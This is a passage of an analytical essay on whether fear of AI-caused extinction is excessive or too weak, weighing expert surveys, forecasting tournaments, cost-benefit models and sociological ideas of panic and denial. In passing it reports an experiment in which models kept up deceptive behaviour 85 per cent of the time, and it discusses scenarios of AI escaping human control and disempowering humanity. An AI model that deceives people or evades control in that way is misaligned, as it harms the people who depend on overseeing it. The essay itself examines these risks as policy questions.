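With no true alarms in six cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5 per cent, that the next alarm is true. The rule starts by treating every possible rate of true alarms as equally likely. That assumption is hard to justify for the end of civilisation, so the result is not a sound estimate for AI. Someone who started out thinking such disasters very unlikely would still think so after the six cases, but mostly because of their starting assumption.

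Some of the six are not clear failures either. People feared what a nuclear war would do, and there has been no such war since both sides acquired the bomb. Landau-Taylor argues that even a large nuclear war would not end civilisation. He may be right, but the absence of a war doesn't show that he is.

The interwar fear of another war is even harder to classify. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. The war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people, by Landau-Taylor's estimate. Baldwin's prediction was false, but it would be odd to conclude that Europeans in 1932 were too worried. A record of exaggerated predictions therefore does not by itself show that people's reactions were excessive.

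A sensible policy can also produce false alarms. Bracanović suggests that people evolved to see hidden agents too readily because missing a real enemy was more harmful than fleeing from a shadow. He uses this to explain why some concern about AI is excessive, but the same difference in harm can justify caution. Suppose that evacuating a hospital ward costs £1,000, and that staying put during a real fire would do £1 million of harm. The staff should evacuate whenever the chance of a fire is above one in 1,000. Evacuations under this rule would be justified even if nearly all of them turned out to be false alarms.

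### Threats that a response removed

A list of past alarms can mislead in another way, because people who act on a warning may prevent the harm that would have proved it right. The best example is the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the layer. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals. They have since phased them out almost entirely, and the layer is slowly recovering.

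Before the Montreal Protocol took effect, scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer and traced it to chlorine from CFCs. That is good evidence that the threat was real, even though manufacturers disputed the theory for years and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had kept selling the chemicals. The evidence would be just as good if everyone had since forgotten about the ozone layer.

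Landau-Taylor lists pollution among the prophecies that failed, though he also says that wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s and that substitutes have replaced chlorofluorocarbons. The prediction that pollution would make the planet uninhabitable may have been wild, but by his own account the air and rivers improved partly because governments acted. Counting such cases as false alarms makes the base rate look more reassuring than it is.

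The year-2000 computer bug is a more disputed example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read "00" as 1900. By an official estimate, American businesses and public bodies spent about $100 billion on the problem. Few serious failures occurred when the date came. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the European Environment Agency named the bug as a possible case of unnecessary precaution for future study.

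Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and many small businesses did much less to prepare for Y2K and also had little trouble. Defenders reply that these places depended less on old, specially written software, and that they benefited when suppliers elsewhere repaired the programs they used. Both points are plausible, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. A country that thought it had few vulnerable computers had good reason to spend little.

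Tests run before the date arrived gave better evidence about the millennium bug. An engineer could set the clock on a test system to a minute before midnight on 31 December 1999 and see what happened. Where the system failed, the threat to it was real. Some faults were also missed, including one in a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women in 2000, and about 150 of them received wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. None of this shows that the whole $100 billion was well spent, since it may have been cheaper to let minor systems break and repair them afterwards. The bug could have been a real threat that some organisations paid too much to remove.

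Anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say that the warning prevented it, so the claim needs evidence in each case. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. Famines occurred, but on a much smaller scale than he expected, largely because new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests. Plant breeders had developed those varieties before his book came out, so his warning deserves little of the credit, and the failed prediction counts against it.

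### Verdicts that change afterwards

The reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows that an alarm can be classed as a panic years later. In early 2002, specialists including Philip Jenkins declined to call it a moral panic, mainly out of tact. Jenkins had recently admitted to being wrong about child pornography. By 2004 other scholars were applying the label, and in 2006 the political scientist John Mueller's book *Overblown* argued that politicians and a "terror industry" had inflated the danger.

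Garland notes that people were calmer by then, but their calm is not evidence of how large the threat had been. The absence of a second attack of the same size is some evidence, but weaker than it looks. The attacks may have stopped because few people were capable of them, because of the security measures that critics thought excessive, or partly by luck. At the end of 2001, nearly 3,000 people had just died and someone had been mailing anthrax to newspapers and senators, so it was reasonable to fear more attacks.

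Mueller and the specialists could therefore both have been right. A reaction can be reasonable given the evidence in 2001 and still turn out larger than the danger required. It becomes harder to defend the longer it continues after the evidence changes, so the case for calling American policy excessive was stronger in 2006 than in early 2002. The European Environment Agency asked its case-study contributors to judge past decisions by what people knew at the time, edie reports, and a fair list of alarms would need the same rule.

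The specialists' tact also affects which alarms get onto lists. If scholars are reluctant to speak of panic while people are mourning, they will tend to leave out alarms that began with many deaths, or add them late. The lists will then contain too few real disasters, and will also miss some overreactions to real disasters. Fear of extinction from AI did not begin with deaths, so critics have been able to call it a panic from the start, before anyone could know how things would turn out.

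## Estimates of the danger from AI and the response each would justify

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that the question of disproportion does not apply to fears about risks such as nuclear power (his article is examined in Cavanagh's *Taxonomies of anxiety*, 2007). He reasoned that a moral panic usually has some event behind it, such as the fights at Clacton, and a researcher can compare the newspapers' story with that event. A risk, in his view, lies in the future, so nobody can settle the conflicting claims about it. If Ungar is right, nobody can say that people fear AI too much or too little.

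Cavanagh finds two reasons behind this conclusion. One is that nobody can know whether a claim about a future harm is true. The other, from the sociologist Ulrich Beck, is that a risk exists only in public discussion of it, so there is nothing to compare the discussion with. Beck's claim is hard to accept, since a crack in a dam exists whether or not anyone has mentioned it.

The point about knowledge is better, but it shows only that nobody can check the outcome yet. People can still judge a decision by comparing its cost with the expected harm. Someone who pays £500 a year to insure a £300 bicycle is paying too much, even if it is stolen, and we can tell this without knowing the probability of theft because the premium exceeds the bicycle's value. Someone who leaves a £300,000 house uninsured to save £200 a year is probably spending too little, even if the house never burns down.

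Cavanagh also doubts that risks and panics are so easy to separate. She studied British press coverage of the internet between 1995 and 2000, which contained folk devils but also many predictions. If predictions could not be called exaggerated, neither could much of that coverage, nor the *Mirror*'s warning that mugging was slowly coming to Britain.

Anyone who can estimate the probabilities can use expected harm to work out an appropriate response, though perhaps not what the criminologist Richard Sparks, quoted by Cavanagh, called a "hypothetically appropriate level of fear".

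### What AI researchers answer

The best-known estimates come from a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted it in October 2023 and describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. When asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", respondents gave a median answer of 5 per cent, or 10 per cent for one version of the question. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

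The answers varied widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, examined 1,321 of them and found that the middle 90 per cent ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

Only 15 per cent of the people invited took part, so worried researchers may be overrepresented. In its *FAQ* of October 2025, AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. But this last reason raises another doubt, because an estimate from someone who has barely thought about a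 subject is weak evidence.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Even well-known researchers who have thought about the risk for years disagree. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 per cent and Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero.

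People who work on existential risk tend to give high estimates. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 people attending a summit on the subject was a 25 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They know the arguments better than most, but people who already think the danger is large are also more likely to choose that work.

Kauk also put the researchers' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers' answers. Kauk thinks the models were probably reproducing their training data, which includes published polls of experts. A reader who consults both a chatbot and the survey may therefore not be getting two independent estimates.

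### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Experts on those threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future, made forecasts and debated them. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent, and the debate hardly narrowed the gap.

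The institute then ran a smaller study to find out why. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who doubted the danger, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Staff at the study's funder and members of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks the groups read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

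A group concerned about AI and a group of sceptics estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also did not mainly disagree about the next few years. They looked for questions that events would answer by 2030, and the answer to one of the best they found would close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction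 of others, as it did for large mammals on most continents.

The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. So they differed partly about when a disaster might come and how complete it would be.

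They also agreed more about what response a given risk would justify than their forecasts suggest. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of most of humanity dying, since both were far too high. On that view, people who gave those two estimates could still want the same laws.

When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then and the experts 8.6 per cent. This counts against the assumption that AI would progress slowly, but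 it doesn't show that the higher estimates of extinction risk were right, because participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to how high their estimates of long-term risk were.

### Forecasts from 2026

These surveys and studies predate most of the AI systems that people use today. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of experts and superforecasters that regularly answers new questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a round from May and June 2026, in which the panellists forecast whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years.

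| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progresses slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progresses rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid case it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Disagreement about how fast AI will advance, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's with their critics, may therefore explain much of the disagreement about how dangerous it is.

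The estimates also depend heavily on what counts as a disaster. The same experts gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. A newspaper could call either outcome a catastrophe, so readers could get very different ideas of what experts expect depending on which estimate it reported.

The University of Queensland (2026) reported on another group of experts, who thought 18 of 24 kinds of risk from AI each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Financial losses alone could meet this definition, and the threshold was about what American organisations spent on the year-2000 bug, so these figures are weak evidence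 about the risk of extinction.

If people took practical measures against the risks, only five of the 24 stayed above 10 per cent. A forecast of harm therefore includes a guess about how people will respond. In the 2023 study, three of the six concerned participants who became less worried said it was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger. In 2026 some panel members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If a forecast is low because it assumes protective laws, it cannot show that those laws are unnecessary. Similarly, the low mugging count for 1973 could not show that the police squads were unnecessary if the squads had caused it.

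### The evidence dilemma

Researchers have no past cases of human extinction to count, and they do not agree on how AI would cause it or what would prevent it. Experiments on current systems supply only some of the missing evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, mentions an experiment in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85 per cent of the time. Researchers cannot infer from that rate when a model would begin to deceive people outside the laboratory, or how society would respond. Incidents involving real AI systems have the same limitation.

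The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. Governments that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared when the danger arrives, because AI can improve quickly. The dilemma alone is not a reason to prefer either choice, but it does mean that waiting for evidence has its own expected harm.

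Lohn, who works at an American research centre on technology and security, thinks a single probability hides how little anyone knows. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star and as many as four could, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. Going by the visible sides alone, a reasonable guess is one in three. Lohn calls the lowest figure Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the highest Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it.

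The same probability can therefore express very different states of knowledge. Someone who says there is a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe may have strong evidence on both sides, with 25 per cent for and 75 per cent against. Or they may have almost no evidence, with 0.1 per cent for, 0.3 per cent against and the rest ignorance. In the second case Belief is 0.1 per cent and Plausibility is 99.7 per cent.

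Lohn sensibly advises asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, but a government that knew the Belief and Plausibility figures would still have to decide what to do. Acting on Belief would mean doing almost nothing, while acting on Plausibility might mean doing almost anything. AI Impacts points out that every policy on a new technology, including leaving it alone, already relies on guesses about the future. It is better to state those guesses so that other people can criticise them.

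### How much safety is worth buying

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates how much spending a given level of risk would justify. He starts from the value of about $10 million that American government agencies put on a life when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American income of about $85,000 a year. If spending removed the whole risk, this would justify roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year for ten or twenty years.

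Spending would probably not remove it all, so Jones built a model in which more money buys less and less safety. People give up some consumption for a number of years, and at the end of that time AI either kills everyone or does not. If they spend a share x of their income, the risk that remains is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

In Jones's model, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the main case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years and spending could remove half of it. Devoting the country's entire output to safety for one year would remove half of that removable risk, which makes α about 6.9. More spending is worthwhile until the next dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones gives no value to future generations in this case and assumes that AI development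 goes ahead.

Jones calculates that Americans should spend 15.8 per cent of national income a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the figure falls to 8.3 per cent. If it is 0.1 per cent, they should spend nothing. Jones also ran the model ten million times with different inputs, including risks anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of income. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

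A simple check suggests that these amounts are too high even if all of Jones's inputs are right. Spending 15.8 per cent of today's average income for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The formula appears to include the effect of ten years of spending but only one year of its cost. If so, correcting it would raise the risk at which spending becomes worthwhile from 0.24 to about 2.4 per cent, and the best amount to spend at Jones's main estimate of 1 per cent would be zero.

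That would not show that spending on AI safety is a waste. The result depends on the assumption that spending a whole year of national output would remove only a quarter of the total risk, and Jones had no data from which to derive that figure. The first few billion dollars might achieve far more than the figure implies, because they could pay for research that nobody has done, or they might achieve nothing. His starting point still holds after the correction, since removing a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying would be worth a great deal if people knew how to do it.

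### One response at three estimates

The simplest way to see what the estimates imply is to keep the response the same. Suppose Americans spent 1 per cent of their income for ten years on making AI safer, which would cost about $8,500 each. The benefit to each person is

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × $10 million.

The table uses the sceptics' final median of 0.12 per cent, the researchers' 5 per cent and the concerned group's 20 per cent. The column for each estimate shows the benefit per person and whether it exceeds the cost. The last column gives the probability at which the benefit would equal the cost.

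| Effect of the spending | Cost | Sceptic (0.12%) | Middle (5%) | Concerned (20%) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 10% of the risk | $8,500 | $1,200, no | $50,000, yes | $200,000, yes | 0.85% |
| Removes 3.3%, as Jones's main case implies | $8,500 | $400, no | $16,500, yes | $66,000, yes | 2.6% |
| Removes 1% | $8,500 | $120, no | $5,000, no | $20,000, yes | 8.5% |
| Removes 10%, but delays AI's benefits | $93,500 | $1,200, no | $50,000, no | $200,000, yes | 9.4% |

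In the top row, the response is excessive for anyone who puts the probability below 0.85 per cent and worthwhile for anyone who puts it higher. This threshold falls between the sceptics' estimate and the typical researcher's. If the same money removed only 1 per cent of the risk, the response would be excessive on the typical researcher's estimate too. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is but disagree about the spending because one of them doubts that it would work.

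The bottom row shows the case where the safety measures delay AI by five years and its benefits would have been worth a fifth of average income, or $17,000 a year. The delay then costs ten times as much as the measures themselves. Nobody knows the real figure, but many informed people expect AI to do good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in a round from April and May 2026, 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

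Economists have also asked how much danger faster growth would justify. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, look for the highest risk that a benevolent planner would accept for that growth. Jones found in an earlier paper that if AI also helped people live longer, fairly large risks could be worth taking, because delaying AI would lead to deaths too. *The AI Dilemma*, another writer's commentary on that paper, shows that the case for taking such risks weakens if the economy can grow without advanced AI.

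The sceptic's answer is no in every row only because the response is expensive. A programme that cost a tenth as much, $850 per person, and removed 10 per cent of the risk would be worth $1,200 per person even at a probability of 0.12 per cent. Charitable funders gave roughly $570 million to AI safety in 2025, which is less than $2 per American. Ten years of giving at that rate would pass the sceptic's test if it removed about 1/700 of the risk. A critic who thinks this giving is excessive must either put the probability much lower than 0.12 per cent or have a reason to think the money achieves almost nothing. Halting AI development for years is a much larger reaction, and even people who think the danger is considerable could reasonably find it too costly.

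All these verdicts are conditional, like the onlooker's remark that the town's protest is a panic if there is no lead in the water. They also judge proportion only by weighing benefits against costs. Someone who thinks companies have no right to impose even a small risk of death on everyone else would reject that calculation at any probability.

The table makes the spending look easier to justify in one way, by treating a catastrophe as the death of everyone now alive. The sceptics and the concerned group were forecasting as far ahead as 2100, when many of those people would have died anyway. The researchers' question had no deadline, and it also covered outcomes in which humanity survives but is disempowered.

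### Objections to the arithmetic

Multiplying a guess by $10 million gives a number that looks exact but is still a guess. The guesses can also be very sensitive to wording. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, so the two figures can't both describe a settled opinion. Experts are more used to probabilities, but the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them exactly 5 per cent, which may have influenced the participants.

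This is a good reason to distrust any single figure but a weaker reason to give up the calculation, because people need to know only whether the risk is above or below the break-even point, as in the comparison of extinction with present harms. Where plausible estimates fall on both sides of that point, the evidence does not support confidently calling the response excessive or inadequate.

The value of a life is also hard to apply here, because economists derive it mostly from small risks, for example from the extra pay that people accept for slightly dangerous jobs. The concerned group's estimate implies that removing a tenth of the risk is worth $200,000 to each person, which is more than two years' income and more than most people could pay. The conclusion in the top row still holds because the cost is only $8,500, but the size of the benefit should not be taken literally.

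The objection from Pascal's wager, which concerned infinite stakes, has a finite version that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If 100 trillion people could live in the future provided humanity survives, a measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 lives on average. A government that reasoned this way might fund almost any scheme whose inventor claimed such an effect. Nobody can tell a one in a billion effect from no effect, or from a harmful one. Slowing AI might have an equally tiny chance of causing extinction, by delaying a technology that would have stopped a pandemic, and the same 100 trillion lives would then count against slowing it.

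The objection is much weaker against the table, which counts only people alive today. Even at the sceptics' estimate, removing a tenth of the risk lowers each person's chance of dying by about one in 8,000. That is roughly an American's chance of dying in a road accident in a year, a risk that governments spend money to reduce.

How much future people should count is a moral question that forecasting cannot settle. Some philosophers think that preventing someone from ever existing does no harm to that person, while others think that the loss of all future generations would be the worst part of extinction. In Jones's model, counting just one future generation the size of the present population raises the recommended spending from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of income. Both figures may be too high, but the increase shows how much the recommendation depends on whether future people are counted.

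Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that a democratic government should not rely on the value of future generations when deciding how much to spend on preventing catastrophes, because that argument would justify reducing the risk even if doing so placed extreme burdens on people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more than governments do now. For AI, that conclusion holds only if a catastrophe is not too improbable and the measures against it work. A person who accepts both conditions can support more spending without holding any view about future generations.

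## Whether calling sceptics complacent is circular too

People who worry about AI often say that sceptics are complacent or in denial. This judgement, R < S(T), requires an estimate of T, just as calling concern excessive does, so the same objection applies.

Suppose the town with the rumour about lead stays quiet. If a laboratory has found lead in forty houses, an onlooker can cite that result as evidence that the residents are complacent. But an onlooker who says "These people are in denial, so the water must be bad" is arguing in a circle, because saying they are in denial already assumes that the water is bad.

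### Cohen on denial

After his work on moral panics, Stanley Cohen wrote *States of Denial*, about how governments and ordinary people avoid facing atrocities and suffering. Garland quotes the three forms of denial that Cohen found in the conduct of governments and other authorities. Suppose that reporters accuse an army of massacring villagers:

- **Literal denial** is the claim that nothing happened. A spokesman says that no villagers died.
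- **Interpretive denial** is the claim that something happened, but not what people think. The spokesman says that the villagers died in crossfire.
- **Implicatory denial** is the claim that what happened was not really bad, or was justified. The spokesman says that the villagers were helping the enemy.

If no villagers died, the spokesman who says so is right, not in denial. An investigator can check by going to the village and looking for graves, so a verdict of denial can rest on independent evidence.

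Sceptical statements about AI fit the same three forms. "Superintelligence is impossible" would be literal denial. Luccioni and LaCroix's view that OpenAI's agents revealed a security failure, not a rogue machine, would be interpretive denial. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reports that some AI researchers accept that superintelligence could replace humanity and think this would be good, which would be implicatory denial. But sorting statements this way does not show that any of them is wrong, and they cannot be checked against physical evidence such as graves, because the catastrophe in question would be in the future.

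Garland places panic, a noisy over-reaction, and denial, a silent under-reaction, at opposite ends of one scale. The appropriate reaction should lie between them, but sociologists have no category for it. Cohen's term "acknowledgement" comes closest, but it refers to governments admitting to atrocities. Garland also suggests Émile Durkheim's idea of "passionate outrage", but suspects that sociologists would find few examples because they prefer criticising to endorsing. Without a defined middle, two people can put the same reaction at opposite ends of the scale, and the scale gives neither of them a reason to change their placement.

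Cohen (2011), in *Whose side were we on?*, argued that moral panics are inherently normative and that people who study them have to take sides. Taking sides is reasonable when the question is whether torture is wrong, but it does not help estimate the probability that people will lose control of AI, which requires evidence.

### Doubt as a failing

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks an AI catastrophe is almost certain, lists about 35 objections to worrying about AI and replies to most of them in a few sentences. Many of his replies are about machines. He answers the objection that someone could always switch a dangerous AI off by saying that nobody can simply switch off a computer virus. A sceptic can dispute this, for instance by arguing that an advanced AI would need far more computing power than a virus and could not hide as easily.

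He also explains why people raise the objections. He writes that some sceptics have not read the literature and others are experts in the wrong subject. Many AI researchers have careers and share options that depend on AI being developed without obstruction, and he compares the industry to tobacco companies that assured the public that cigarettes were safe. Quoting the risk researcher Seth Baum, he adds that superintelligence may threaten people's sense of self-worth, which gives them a reason to reject the idea even if it is true.

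Yampolskiy defines "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, adapting definitions of climate change denial. Brisman and South (2015), in *New “Folk Devils,” Denials and Climate Change*, apply Cohen's ideas to organised opposition to climate science, where decades of temperature measurements support the charge of denial. Yampolskiy accepts that the evidence about superintelligence is weaker, so he calls doubt about it "skepticism". But he means the consensus of the AI safety community, many of whose members presumably joined because they were already worried. To the objection that most AI researchers are not worried, he replies, correctly, that nobody gets to vote on the truth, but this also defeats his own appeal to consensus.

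Yampolskiy's main remedy is education, because he thinks it is hard for an intelligent person to study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study are a counterexample, since weeks of reading and debate barely changed their estimates. If he answered that they must have been in denial, no sceptic could count as evidence against his claim.

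A longer survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), sorts objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". This classification assumes that every objection is mistaken, although the survey also tries to refute them. For example, the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that the future is too uncertain for anyone to consider such dangers meaningfully. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that a lack of imagination is no excuse for ignoring long-term risks. But someone can vividly imagine a runaway AI and still think it unlikely.

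### Explanations aimed at both sides

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) collected arguments from both sides, using 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast that were released between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest said about the risks of AI and split the arguments into premises. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the results and produced a final version.

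The models labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. If an argument needed a premise the guest had not stated, the models added it and marked it as implicit. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

The guests reached 209 conclusions about extinction, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared 9,182 pairs of conclusions, each with an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion from different speakers, and classified 82 per cent of the pairs as contradictory. They then looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. On average, 40 per cent of these were about cause and effect, 26 per cent were forecasts, 19 per cent were about current facts and 11 per cent were about values.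 If the models classified these disagreements correctly, the guests disagreed mainly about T. But one interviewer chose all the guests, and the students checked the extraction of the arguments but not the comparisons.

Koçak and colleagues do not judge who is right or why people hold their views, but some of the guests did. Six blamed inadequate caution on complacency and denial. They said that people do not feel the danger because no catastrophe has happened, and that researchers avoid the subject because it is unsettling. On the other side, two guests blamed a century of stories about robots taking over, and one compared talk of doom to a new religion. Another said that prominent men in science fear AI because they are used to being the cleverest person in the room.

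The table asks of each explanation whether it works only if the opponent is already known to be wrong.

| Explanation | Aimed at | Does it work only if the opponent is already known to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Their income depends on AI | Sceptics | No. It is a reason to give their word less weight, though not their arguments |
| No catastrophe has happened, so they feel safe | Sceptics | No, if this is their only reason, because it is a poor one however dangerous AI is |
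| They find the danger too unsettling to think about | Sceptics | Yes, unless there is evidence that they avoid the subject. People who think a danger is small also spend little time on it |
| Films taught them to fear robots | Worried people | Yes. A film can give someone a fear that turns out to be justified |
| They invent a mechanism when someone asks how AI would kill people | Worried people | No. A listener can ask them and judge the answer, and the comparison with religion adds nothing |
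| AI threatens their pride | Both | Yes |

Yampolskiy uses pride to explain why people dismiss superintelligence, while the podcast guest used it to explain why people dread it. If wounded pride can produce either belief, then finding it in someone is no evidence of which belief is mistaken. The explanation seems convincing only to a listener who has already decided which side is wrong.

Using an explanation marked "yes" to discount an opponent's opinion would also break Christensen's independence principle, whichever side does it.

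Complacency is easier to establish when it means not bothering to check. A dam owner who skips inspections for years is careless even if the wall is sound. A company that released a powerful AI system without testing it would be careless in the same way. This criticism requires agreement that the system could be dangerous enough to be worth testing, which is a much weaker premise than that the threat is large. It does not apply to sceptics who have studied the arguments and found them weak.

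### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy admits that he would benefit if his field grew, and suggests giving disputed claims to impartial juries of scientists from other fields. The proposal is fair-minded, but it fits badly with his complaint that people without training in AI safety comment on it too freely. A jury would also need a rule for inconclusive evidence, such as the burden of proof that courts place on one side.

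Yampolskiy argues that AI developers, like the makers of any other product, have to show that their systems are safe, and that critics do not have to show that they are dangerous. He has a good case, because the company makes the profit and knows the product best, while other people bear the risk without having agreed to it. American drug companies, for example, have to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it.

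The best reply is that no developer could meet this burden. Yampolskiy himself compares meeting it to proving that a pit bull is safe around everyone, and thinks the most anyone can show is some probability of safe behaviour. A requirement that nobody can satisfy amounts to a ban, and a ban needs its own justification. Lawmakers could ask for good evidence instead of proof, as drug regulators do when they rely on clinical trials. But how strict the tests should be depends on how much harm the product might do, so lawmakers would still face the dispute about T.

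Andreessen argued on the podcast that the burden of proof falls on people who predict doom from AI, because extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof and their predictions cannot even be tested. His argument also needs the premise, which the models marked as implicit, that "AI will destroy humanity" is an extraordinary claim. Worried people reject that premise. Yampolskiy, on the same podcast, compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, so for him the extraordinary claim is that people could stay in control. A claim is extraordinary if it is very improbable given what people already know, and each man had judged the probabilities before applying the rule.

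The argument from freedom is a better reason to put the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI. People may normally make and sell what they like unless someone can show that it harms others. A bookseller, for example, does not have to prove that a book is harmless.

The best reply is that this rule suits mistakes that people can correct afterwards. If AI could kill everyone, conclusive evidence might arrive too late to use, and three podcast guests argued that there would be no second chance. The AI researcher Yann LeCun disagrees because he expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards along the way and use good systems against rogue ones. Koçak and colleagues identify whether failures would be recoverable as one of the root disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy. Who should bear the burden of proof therefore depends partly on the facts in dispute.

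A burden of proof also determines what people should do, not what they should believe. A court that acquits a defendant has not found that he is innocent. Similarly, a law could reasonably stop a company from releasing an AI system that the company had not shown to be safe, even if the people who called the system harmless were right.

### The costs of the two mistakes

The appeal to unequal losses is more promising because it starts from the fact that nobody knows T. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a version in which people lose little by starting early if the dangers are easy to avert, but lose a lot by starting late if they are not. Needless safety research wastes some money, whereas failing to do necessary research could kill everyone.

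The best reply is that caution can require large sacrifices. Yampolskiy also suggests considering a temporary moratorium on research into artificial general intelligence, which would mean giving up far more than safety research does. His survey also argues that a safe superintelligence might solve all the other threats to humanity's existence, and five podcast guests expected advanced AI to help with such threats. If they are right, a moratorium would leave people exposed to those threats for longer, and that mistake could be irreversible too.

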